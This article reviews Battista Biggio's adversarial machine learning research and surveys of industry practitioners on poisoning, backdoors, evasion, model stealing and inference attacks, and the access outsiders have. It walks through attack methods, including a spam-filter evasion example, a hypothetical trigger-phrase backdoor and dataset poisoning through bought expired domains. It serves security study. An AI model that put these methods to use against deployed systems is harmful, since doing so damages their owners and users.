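# Battista Biggio and practitioner studies of machine learning security in industry

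## Attacks on machine learning and the threat models behind them

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine learning model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's history, dates the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a filter trained on examples while keeping the message readable. Ten years later, other researchers found a similar weakness in image-recognition networks, and the number of papers grew quickly. Most of these researchers attacked a model on its own, outside any product. Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer, Battista Biggio and others have since published studies, starting in 2022, that asked practitioners (people who build, deploy or manage machine learning systems in companies) what they know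 about the attacks, which ones they have met, and how much access outsiders have to their data and models.

Biggio is a full professor at the University of Cagliari in Italy, where he received his doctorate in 2010. Since 2015 he has also managed research and development at Pluribus One, a cybersecurity company he co-founded, so he has both a commercial and an academic stake in the subject. His early papers developed attacks. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that an attacker who controlled some of the training data could subvert a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), they computed the most damaging example to add to the training data. They tested the attack on a classifier trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, and in the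 published runs, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues got malicious PDF files past detectors already trained to catch them, without altering the training data.

### Six attacks on one spam filter

A model is a function *f* with parameters ω, which training adjusts until *f*(*x*, ω) ≈ *y* for the training examples *x* and their labels *y*. In a spam filter, *x* records which words an email contains, *y* is "spam" or "legitimate", and in the simplest filters ω is a list of weights, one per word. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) identify six attacks as the most studied in research. The attacks differ in which part of this formula the attacker targets.

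**Poisoning** means altering training data or labels so that the resulting model performs worse. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attack emails contained an entire English dictionary. The filter's owner correctly labels such emails as spam, so after the next round of training the filter treats ordinary words as evidence of spam. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The attack harms availability, because the service stops being useful. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack needed, because the emails were so long that at 2% of the messages they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original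 mail together.

A **backdoor** is a pattern planted in training that later makes the model give an output the attacker chose. Suppose a spammer gets a few dozen messages containing the phrase "cobalt teapot" into the training data under the label "legitimate". The filter otherwise works normally, so nobody notices, but any later spam containing the phrase gets through. The attacker manipulates first the training data and then the incoming email. This attack violates integrity, because the system runs as usual but gives wrong answers where the attacker wants them. Getting the messages labelled "legitimate" is the difficult part. Nelson and colleagues assumed that a filter's owner would mark everything the attacker sent as spam, which rules out this version of the attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning that Biggio co-authored, describes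 how a backdoor can also enter when a company downloads a ready-made model or pays an outsider to train one.

In an **evasion** attack, which also harms integrity, the spammer alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, without interfering with training. The spammer might misspell "lottery" or pad the message with words from business correspondence. Researchers call the altered email an adversarial example.

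**Model stealing** means copying a model's behaviour without the owner's consent, usually by querying it. The attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. This breaches confidentiality, since the model is the owner's intellectual property, and the attacker can also use a stolen filter to practise evading the original. This has happened to a commercial spam filter. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) answers a public vulnerability notice according to which outsiders could collect the scores that the company's product wrote into email headers, build a copycat model from them, and use it to craft emails that score well.

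**Membership inference** means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Someone who holds a leaked email could submit it to the filter and look at the score. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the company trained the filter on that email. To judge what counts as unusual, the attacker can train substitute models on data she chooses, so that she knows which records were included. The attack harms the confidentiality of the training data without altering the system.

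**Attribute inference**, or property inference, also attacks the confidentiality of the data, but the attacker wants to learn a sensitive property of the training data and usually infers it from the model's weights, ω. For example, the weights a filter gives to drug names might reveal that it was trained on a hospital's mail. As Grosse and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker feeds ω into a second model trained to recognise the property. She therefore needs access to the parameters, which an outsider who can only send emails does not have.

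### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. From 2006, Marco Barreno and other researchers at Berkeley classified attacks on learning systems along similar lines. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014, online 2017) adopted that taxonomy, with credit, and turned it into a procedure that a designer could follow before deploying a classifier.

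The attacker's goal is to violate integrity, availability or confidentiality (Biggio and his co-authors mostly write "privacy"), for either particular samples or any sample. The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the system gives. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the internal parameters and black-box otherwise, though some authors add "gray-box" for partial knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it sorts email and has a fair idea of what it was trained on.

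Capability covers how much of the training data the attacker can alter, which features of an input they can change and by how much, and how many inputs they can submit (the query budget). The application sets some of these limits. For example, an attacker who modifies malware to disguise it must keep it working as malware.

Evasion of a simple spam filter shows what these assumptions do. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if word *i* is in the email and 0 if not, and let the filter compute

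*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *w*₀,

passing the email as legitimate when *g*(*x*) < 0. The attacker wants the lowest score she can reach while changing at most *n*max words. If she knows the weights, the solution is almost trivial: go through the words from the largest absolute weight downwards, disguise those that count towards spam, insert those that count against it, and stop after *n*max changes.

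A hypothetical email has a score of 2.5. Disguising "lottery" (weight 1.2) lowers the score to 1.3, inserting "meeting" (weight −0.9) lowers it to 0.4, and inserting "invoice" (weight −0.6) lowers it to −0.2, which lets the email pass. If no other available words would lower the score more, an attacker limited to two changes cannot get this email through, even with full knowledge of the filter.

Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on real mail, training eight versions of such a filter on 10,000 emails and testing them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight versions performed very similarly. When the attacker could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the version, all the spam got through, even with the filter set strictly enough to misclassify a tenth of legitimate mail as spam.

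An attacker who cannot see a spam filter's weights can gather her own emails, train a surrogate filter on them, work out her changes against the surrogate and hope that they also fool the real one. In PDF experiments published in 2013, Biggio and colleagues compared this situation with one in which the attacker knew the weights. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt a PDF. With full knowledge of a linear detector, she nearly always evaded it after 5 to 10 additions. With only 100 files from which to build a surrogate, a fifth of the size of the real training set, she did only slightly worse. Results were similar when the surrogate learned from the files' true labels and never consulted the target, so cutting off feedback would not have helped the defender much. However, the attacker still knew which features the detector used and what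 type of classifier it was, and her files came from the same source as the defender's.

Other attacks depend more on what the attacker knows. Nelson and colleagues also tried to make SpamBayes block a specific legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by poisoning the filter with words the attacker guessed would appear in that email. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the poisoning changed how the filter classified 60% of the targeted emails. Better guesses made the attack more effective.

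Capability is a harder limit. If the same filter sorts only documents that a company's own staff have written, and no outsider can submit a document to it, then *n*max is zero for every outsider and evasion from outside is impossible, even for someone who has the model's weights.

### From a test of a model to a company's risk

Biggio and his co-authors acknowledge that their assumptions favour the attacker. In the 2012 poisoning paper, the attacker knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but defend it because a real attacker could use similar data instead and because the result is a worst-case analysis. Cinà and colleagues justify white-box attacks on training data in the same way, and add that such attacks are particularly useful for evaluating defences.

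Assuming a strong attacker is a sound way to test a model, and the history of PDF detectors shows that testing against a weak one can make a model look safer than it is. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could think of had worked on just 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear classifier, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. An attack computed from the classifier's own gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest, later defeated detectors of this kind.

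A company also needs to know whether any attacker is in the position that the test assumes, and whether the attack would be worth the trouble. In its reply to the vulnerability notice, Proofpoint did not deny that outsiders could copy the model. It argued that the copy would help a spammer only if Proofpoint stopped updating its spam rules, which it updates every five minutes, if the customer's mail servers returned bounce messages with the scores attached, and if the customer relied on this one engine to detect spam, which by Proofpoint's account the vast majority do not. It rated the severity at 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Proofpoint had an incentive to play the problem down, and the same notice lists all versions of the product as affected. But its three conditions concern the service around the model, so testing the model alone could not have shown whether they held.

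Research on poisoning likewise shows that attacks are possible, but not how likely they are in practice. Nelson and colleagues established that 1% of the training messages can ruin a spam filter, but Grosse and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody knew how many companies let a stranger supply that much of their training data. Even a possible attack is not likely if it costs more than it brings in, or if a stolen password would serve the attacker just as well.

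Four studies draw on practitioners and incident reports for this kind of information. Bieringer, Grosse, Biggio and others interviewed practitioners. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Grosse, Biggio and others collected incidents. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* is based on a survey of 271 practitioners. Biggio co-wrote all but the last.

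| Study | Year | Authors | Method | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview study | 2022 | Bieringer, Grosse, Backes, Biggio, Krombholz | Semi-structured interviews | 15 practitioners | How do practitioners understand AML? |
| *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | 2022 online, 2023 in journal | Grosse, Bieringer, Besold, Biggio, Krombholz | Anonymous questionnaire with some open answers | 139 practitioners | Which attacks have practitioners met, which worry them, and why? |
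| Incident collection | 2024 | Grosse, Bieringer, Besold, Biggio, Alahi | Analysis of earlier reports and newly gathered cases | 32 incidents | What did attackers target, and what made the incidents possible? |
| *Towards More Practical Threat Models* | 2023 online, 2024 at conference | Grosse, Bieringer, Besold, Alahi | Anonymous multiple-choice questionnaire | 271 practitioners | Do academic threat models match the access that companies give? |

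## What practitioners understand, fear and have seen

### Fifteen interviews

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, to learn how they pictured an attack on their own systems. The study covers only small firms because two large multinational companies declined to take part after internal risk assessments. The interview dates are unclear because the paper gives April to July 2019 but also states that the interviews were remote because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

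Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The participant described a current project, drew its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to running the trained model) on a digital whiteboard, and talked through possible threats to it. The interviewers then gave the participant short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference and asked them to add any relevant ones to the drawing in another colour. This order separated the threats people thought of unprompted from those they recognised once told. As a group, the participants knew machine learning well, answering 6.6 of 8 quiz questions correctly on average, where guessing would have yielded 2.7. But only one of the 14 who rated their knowledge of attacks claimed to be familiar with any, and the attack was evasion.

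Many interviewees did not separate AML from non-AML security, such as access control and encryption. One who worked in healthcare reasoned that evasion would require an attacker to know how and where the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". But evasion involves no intrusion that keys could prevent, since the altered input arrives the same way as any other input. A colleague at the same company thought membership inference was possible "only if you break in", although an attacker needs only the model's outputs. Another interviewee associated the word "backdoor" with malicious Python modules.

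Some of these answers may be less confused than they look. If outsiders cannot query a model, an attacker has to break in before trying membership inference. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat machine learning security separately from other security. They also found that interviewees did not simply use "data breach" and "membership inference" interchangeably. Eleven people mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two came up together only twice.

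The interviewees took it for granted that someone might steal a password, but 7 of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack a model. One who worked on medical applications said, "I'm not sure what the benefit is." Four placed the responsibility on others, such as a client or another team. One interviewee's company let users upload images, which could allow poisoning, but the interviewee set the risk aside because the company had not seen much of it yet.

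Unlike most researchers, interviewees also rarely considered a model on its own. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or pipelines, and five placed the classifier inside a larger system. One said, "The models are chained one after the other". In such a chain, the second model sees only what the first one outputs from an altered input, so an attack that succeeds against either model alone may fail against the two combined. Thinking about whole systems did not always help people name a threat. One participant, asked to specify an attack, answered "It's like everywhere" and then mentioned internal and external threats.

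Five of the 15 participants did not mention AML until the interviewers did. Six felt insecure about it once the subject came up, including three of those five. Self-reported expertise was a poor guide to what participants understood. One who claimed no knowledge of security or AML correctly described how a customer could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and build a model from them. Another, who said they had completed lectures on AML, seemed to think that poisoning applied specifically to neural networks.

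Only one interviewee, who worked in cybersecurity, described real attacks. This person had seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes", who probably did not know that researchers had a name for it. Bieringer and colleagues count this as evidence of adversarial machine learning in practice. The evidence is weak because the phrase "the AI or the processes" does not show whether the criminals fooled a model or only found a hole in the procedure around it.

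### What 139 practitioners had seen

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common such events are. For their survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited 139 practitioners without pay, first through their own contacts and then by direct message in online communities for people who work with machine learning. One of these communities was for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks, whose users presumably know more about AML than most practitioners. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Both facts suggest that the sample leans towards people interested in the subject.

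The questionnaire described five real attacks and one the researchers had invented, in which someone alters training data "to delete an untrained model". Respondents rated this impossible attack significantly less relevant than every real one, so most probably read the descriptions with some care, although a few still reported high concern about it. Two of the researchers then coded the free-text answers, attaching labels such as "doubting attacker" and comparing their choices over four rounds. The published figures count the labels on which both coders agreed, not people, since one answer could receive several labels.

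Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Their descriptions varied because "circumvention" is a broad word.

| Event described | People | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other non-AML security event | 4 | 2.9% |
| Unclear | 9 | 6.5% |

The four other security events were two thefts of computing power, a botnet and an interception of traffic between two workflows. The unclear answers included "no details" and "brute force attacks". Grosse and colleagues assumed that the data breaches were unrelated to machine learning but could not be sure.

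The evidence for some of the five AML cases is weak. Of the three evasion reports, one concerned job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two concerned image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If nobody did, these were accidental failures, which leaves three cases, or about 2% of the sample. One of the two poisoning reports contains little detail beyond the fact that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, the most informative answer in the survey, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. These insiders had legitimate access to the labels and needed no technical skill to do harm.

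Respondents blurred attacks and accidents elsewhere too. Six of the labels on evasion were for answers that called it relevant but not a security issue, and one respondent suggested that it "may be a case of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned its training data too closely. Another reported "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a detector's training data, and then explained that a badly configured filter had caused the problem. This confusion can make the count of attacks too high or too low, because people may report an accident as an attack or mistake a successful attack for an ordinary drop in the model's performance.

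The five cases may undercount AML for other reasons too. The questionnaire asked people to describe only their most severe circumvention, and 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one, so someone who described a major data breach could have left out a minor evasion. In answer to a later question, one respondent described another case that looks like evasion, though they mentioned it under membership inference. Users tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results so that others could get past them. Also, 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a product. If none of them reported a circumvention, the share of people reporting one among the remaining 104 would be 23% instead of 17.3%.

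Respondents could also report only what they had noticed. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, none of whom monitored their models for AML attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which might reveal poisoning that ruins a model but would barely change after a few successful evasions. The exception to the general lack of reported attacks was a data scientist who worked on military intelligence and said of AML, "we see it all the time". This remark cannot be checked, but attacks may be frequent in a few fields even if practitioners across healthcare, marketing and finance rarely report them.

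### What they fear and who takes precautions

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 survey respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI before naming any attack. They assigned the answers 52 labels for data, 35 for security issues outside adversarial machine learning (AML), 21 for AML, 20 for organisational problems such as convincing managers that a risk exists, and 16 for privacy. Seven of the AML labels were for poisoning, three for evasion and one for model stealing. The ranking may understate concern about AML, because more than half of the data labels stand for answers such as "data security" or "data leak", which could refer to membership inference, an AML attack, or to a lost laptop.

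About half of respondents rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the following 12 months as low or very low, while 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

An earlier Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), had found similar priorities. The team interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them large and ten of them in cybersecurity. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said that AML "looks futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that practitioners still saw AML as futuristic, but noted that two to three years had passed between the surveys.

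Poisoning was the most feared attack in both studies. When Kumar and colleagues asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most, ten respondents chose poisoning, six model stealing and only two adversarial examples, even though academic work has concentrated on evasion. The researchers suspect that many people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to produce discriminatory messages. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 people, poisoning received the highest average rating, but it was also listed first. The researchers could not randomise the order, and they concede that respondents may have rated later attacks lower because they were getting tired. The agreement with the 2020 interviews makes the result more believable, but the order may still have affected the ratings.

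How much people know is harder to compare across studies, because each measured it differently. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners between July and October 2020 and described their awareness of security and privacy as relatively low. The awareness score runs from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware, so the median of 0.39 describes the spread within the group and doesn't establish that the group as a whole knew little. However, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks in the questionnaire, although each came with a short explanation. The 65% who called the security of their models important or very important were no more aware than the rest. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning but not with academic degree.

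Boenisch and colleagues told potential participants what the study was about and did not pay them, and acknowledged that this might attract people who already cared about the subject. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting on a freelancing platform, paying $89 and not mentioning security in the advertisement. Nearly half of their 21 interviewees did not know about AML, and only one had implemented a defence against it. This is consistent with the idea that volunteers for security surveys may know more than their colleagues, but freelancers are not typical practitioners either, and 21 people are too few to give a reliable percentage.

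Practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues gave practical reasons for the lack of defences. Clients and managers did not ask for them, company training covered passwords and phishing, and nobody had clear responsibility for the security of a model. One said of the company's security team, "We have never worked on a project together". Another, who forecast government finances, thought a bank would refuse any defence that made its model less accurate. Mink and colleagues treat these reasons as barriers to be removed, but they did not establish that every system needed a defence, and for some systems doing nothing may have been reasonable.

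Grosse and colleagues looked for the same kind of explanation statistically, counting how many of seven types of precaution each respondent's organisation took, including documentation, security testing, human oversight and plans for responding to incidents. Organisations took more precautions where the respondent had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), where the respondent expected an attack (p = 0.013), and where machine learning projects were more mature, from first evaluations to models several years in production (p = 0.004). Company size made no difference. Companies may learn from being attacked, but the causation could also run the other way, since a company that tests its systems and investigates incidents will notice more of them.

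Respondents with training in adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than respondents without it did, but not the invented one. Their training seems to have made them worry more about real attacks, rather than about anything that sounded technical. It is less certain that they also took more precautions, because the paper's main text reports a strong effect (p = 0.0024) while its appendix gives p = 0.05 for the same comparison.

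Grosse and colleagues tested whether company size, project maturity, work in healthcare or IT security, education, technical role or knowledge of AML predicted who had experienced a circumvention, and found that none did. This does not mean that attackers choose their targets at random. Only 24 people reported any exposure, so all but large differences would be hard to detect. The circumventions also ranged from sabotaged labels to stolen computing power, and there is no reason to expect one factor to predict both.

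### Why practitioners dismiss an attack

Grosse and colleagues also asked the 139 survey respondents why they considered each attack relevant or irrelevant to their work. The table gives frequent reasons, with the number of labels in brackets. They left out backdoors because the answers resembled those on poisoning.

| Attack | Reasons for calling it relevant | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
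|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in this application (10), harms performance (9), leads to wrong decisions (4) | Attacker cannot reach the data (14), does not fit the use case (9), doubts about the attacker (8) |
| Evasion | Harms performance (11), leads to wrong decisions (4), easy to do (4) | Attacker cannot reach the data (11), does not fit the use case (10), doubts about the attacker (7) |
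| Membership inference | Data breach (21), breach of regulations (3), leaks business information (3) | Does not fit the use case (10), data not sensitive (9), attacker cannot query the model (3) |
| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8), profit for a competitor (5), financial loss (4) | Does not fit the use case (13), attacker cannot query the model (7), hard to do (4) |

People who took an attack seriously mostly thought about its consequences, which for model stealing were commercial. One respondent pointed to the cost of training large networks. People who dismissed an attack mostly thought about the attacker. Lack of access to the data or the model accounts for 35 labels across the four attacks and was the most common objection to both poisoning and evasion. Some of the answers filed under "use case" also describe a lack of access. For instance, one respondent's company trained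 its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, so an outsider had little chance of interfering with the data. Doubts about the attacker's motives or abilities, which nearly half of the 15 interviewees had voiced, account for another 21 labels.

The argument that a system is safe because attackers cannot access it is sound if they do in fact lack access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a system's vulnerability depends on both its purpose and how a company deploys it, so the same application may be safe in one deployment and exposed in another.

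But these are respondents' own judgements of their systems, and some respondents misunderstood what access an attack requires. Five labels mark answers that dismissed evasion with an argument about training data, which evasion does not alter. Mink and colleagues found the same mistake in an interviewee whose company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet. The interviewee believed that adversarial examples could arise only if someone got deep into the company's internal systems and modified the data there, but any client who could query the models could try an attack. Another interviewee, in banking, relied on the security team as the first line of defence, although clients were allowed to query the models and read the outputs, and a dishonest client could use those queries to extract data.

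## How much access outsiders have to deployed systems

Practitioners who dismissed poisoning or evasion most often argued that attackers could not reach the data. Grosse and colleagues, this time without Biggio, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models* to find out how much access outsiders have. They concluded that each of the six attacks is possible against some companies' systems, but that research papers often assume more access than companies give. The second conclusion is better supported for poisoning than for attacks that query a model.

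### Turning threat models into questions

A threat model depends largely on access, so the questionnaire asked about the training data, the model's parameters, its inputs in use and its outputs. Respondents chose one project and marked each of these as accessible to third parties, under access control or not accessible. They also estimated how much of the training data came from public sources and how many outputs a third party could request over the model's lifetime. Grosse and colleagues combined the answers to identify which attacks an outsider might attempt. For instance, they counted a system as open to backdoors if outsiders had access to both its training data and its inputs.

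Respondents could answer these questions without knowing anything about attacks, but they were describing their own systems, and the instructions allowed educated guesses for the amounts. "Third party" meant anyone at all, while employees and clients counted as inside the company. The bank in Mink and colleagues' interviews could therefore appear closed to outsiders even though its clients could query its models.

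The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online communities, including one devoted to machine learning security. Most respondents (77.1%) worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Only 51.7% had models in production, and most of the others were still developing models or evaluating uses for them. An unreleased model has no outside users, so some reports of "no access" may describe unfinished projects rather than well-guarded ones. The researchers excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe companies that build or adapt models.

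Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and theirs was not random. Some findings also rest on very few people, as 4.1% of the sample is 11 respondents. Seventy of the 271 respondents left some questions blank, and most percentages are shares of all 271, so they understate how common each answer was among those who replied.

### Which attacks outsiders could attempt

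The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave them no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without revealing outputs. A separate 25.1% of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions involved. Without them, the two largest groups make up about 44% and 34%.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
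|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Inputs and parameters | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

For every attack in the table, at least a few systems give outsiders the kind of access it requires. The table does not show whether the attacks would succeed or be worth an attacker's time.

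Few companies publish their parameters, so the gap between white-box and black-box evasion supports the complaint that researchers assume too much access. But in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2022) note that attackers can run white-box attacks on a stolen copy of a model. The 4.1% therefore counts only companies that publish their parameters, and more may be vulnerable.

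In roughly 10% of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but not choose its inputs, as when a shop displays prices set by a model. Almost all research on model stealing assumes that the attacker chooses the inputs, so Grosse and colleagues recommend studying what someone could learn by observation alone, for both model stealing and membership inference. For companies that accept inputs but hide the outputs, the researchers recommend more work on whether an attack prepared on a substitute model still works when the attacker has neither the real model nor its data.

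The paper reports in one place that 39.5% of respondents allowed outsiders to query their model, but its list of access patterns adds up to at least 46.4%. The survey therefore supports only a rough estimate of two in five respondents or a little more.

### Query budgets

An attacker who can query a model may still run out of queries. Grosse and colleagues compared the limits that respondents reported with the number of queries published attacks need. They took the figures for model stealing from a survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, and those for black-box evasion from another survey, *Back in Black* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2021). Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, whereas most attacks needed a number in between. For example, the attacks in 8 of the 11 evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range.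 The researchers concluded that the papers "assume unpractical amounts of queries".

A company that allows 100,000 queries also allows 1,000, so the relevant figure for an attacker is the share of companies that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. The last column below, which does not appear in the paper, gives this share by adding up the percentages in the column before it.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need it | Model-stealing papers that need it | Respondents with a limit in this range | Respondents who allow this range or more |
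|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% | 44.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% | 24.1% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. The original table also lists 11 and 40 in its "unlimited" row. These are the column totals rather than counts of papers that assume an unlimited budget, since any attack fits within one.

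An evasion attack that needs 1,000 queries could be used against the 24.1% of respondents who allow at least that many (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6), which is more than half of the 44.4% who allow any queries. Reducing the requirement to a handful of queries would make the attack usable against at most another 20% of the sample. Attacks that need a mid-range number of queries are therefore not impractical just because few companies set limits in that range. Grosse and colleagues recognise this in their discussion and estimate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target 28.8–44.4% of the models. In their summary of the findings, they nevertheless call the query budgets in the literature unpractical.

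The criticism is stronger for model stealing, because the attacks in 26 of the 40 papers need more than 1,000 queries and those in ten need more than 100,000, which only about one respondent in six allows. The researchers also note that a company can easily introduce a limit. If every company with unlimited access capped it below 100 queries, the share allowing 100 or more would fall from 28.9% to 13.3%. This is a good reason to follow their recommendation to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, but it depends on what companies might do later rather than what they reported in 2023.

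The comparison also mixes units, because the survey asked about queries over a model's entire lifetime, while papers on evasion count the queries needed to alter a single input. Slides from the conference talk *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) label the requirement "per attack point". According to Mahmood and colleagues, one of the attacks that used the fewest queries needed 73 per image on average against one network. At that rate, a lifetime limit of 1,000 queries would allow about 13 altered images. That might be enough to get one forged document accepted, but not for a spammer who needs a new message every hour. An attacker might get around the limit by opening several accounts, which the survey did not ask about.

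Oliynyk and colleagues warn that query budgets for model stealing are comparable only between models of the same size, because larger models generally take more queries to copy. If the attacker knows a model's structure, one method recovers the parameters of some simple types by solving equations, using one to four queries per parameter. A spam filter with 100 word weights and a constant would take between 101 and 404 queries, whereas a network with a million parameters would take at least a million. In the survey, 53% of respondents had models with only 10 to 1,000 input features. If many of these are simple models, attackers could copy them with few queries. The survey did not cover parameter counts, but there was no significant correlation between input size and the number of queries allowed, so companies with small models do not seem to protect them with tighter limits.

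Some of the 36.5% in the "none" row probably allow a few queries, because the questionnaire had no "none" option and its lowest answer was "fewer than 10". The paper also describes three groups, together 26.3%, who allowed fewer than 10 queries, which is too many people to fit into the "fewer than 100" row. This matters for evasion because an attacker who has perfected an altered input on a substitute model needs only one query.

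### Public data and third-party models

Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that they could. But a dataset that outsiders cannot access may still contain material from the internet. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources, and 47.1% took none.

Grosse and colleagues compared the share of public data that respondents used with the share of training data altered by the attacks in Cinà and colleagues' survey of poisoning research. By their count, the attacks in 13 of the survey's 16 poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Of the attacks in 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10–30% and 12 altered less. Among the respondents, 30.3% used no public data, 20.4% used some but less than 10%, and fewer than 10.7% used between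 10% and 30%. The researchers concluded that many papers study a situation that is rare in practice.

The last of these figures is only an estimate, because the questionnaire had no option between 15% and 25% for respondents with 20% public data. The argument about cumulative access applies here too, since a company with 60% public data has more than enough for an attack that alters 20%. The researchers calculate that an attack altering 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of cases.

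That calculation treats all public data as data an attacker can alter, which is far too pessimistic. A company might take 80% of its training images from the web, but they would come from thousands of websites with different owners, and an attacker would have to control every site to alter them all. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of gaining such control in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets.

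These shares are far smaller than the 10–30% in most poisoning papers, so the claim that researchers assume too much looks right for poisoning, even for a company that trains only on public data. An attacker might control more of a small dataset collected from a few websites. But low shares do not make companies safe. Carlini and colleagues note that some attacks on uncurated data need only 0.01% of the data, but the attacks they cite also altered the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind, and six of the ten datasets have since adopted their recommended check that a downloaded image matches the original.

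Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that alter less than 10% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues' cost calculations suggest that the target should be below 1% for large web datasets. Nelson and colleagues' attack on a spam filter works at about 1%, and it also reveals a gap in the questionnaire. A company's incoming mail is not a public source, and a respondent could truthfully say that third parties cannot access the collected messages, but any stranger can add to them by sending an email.

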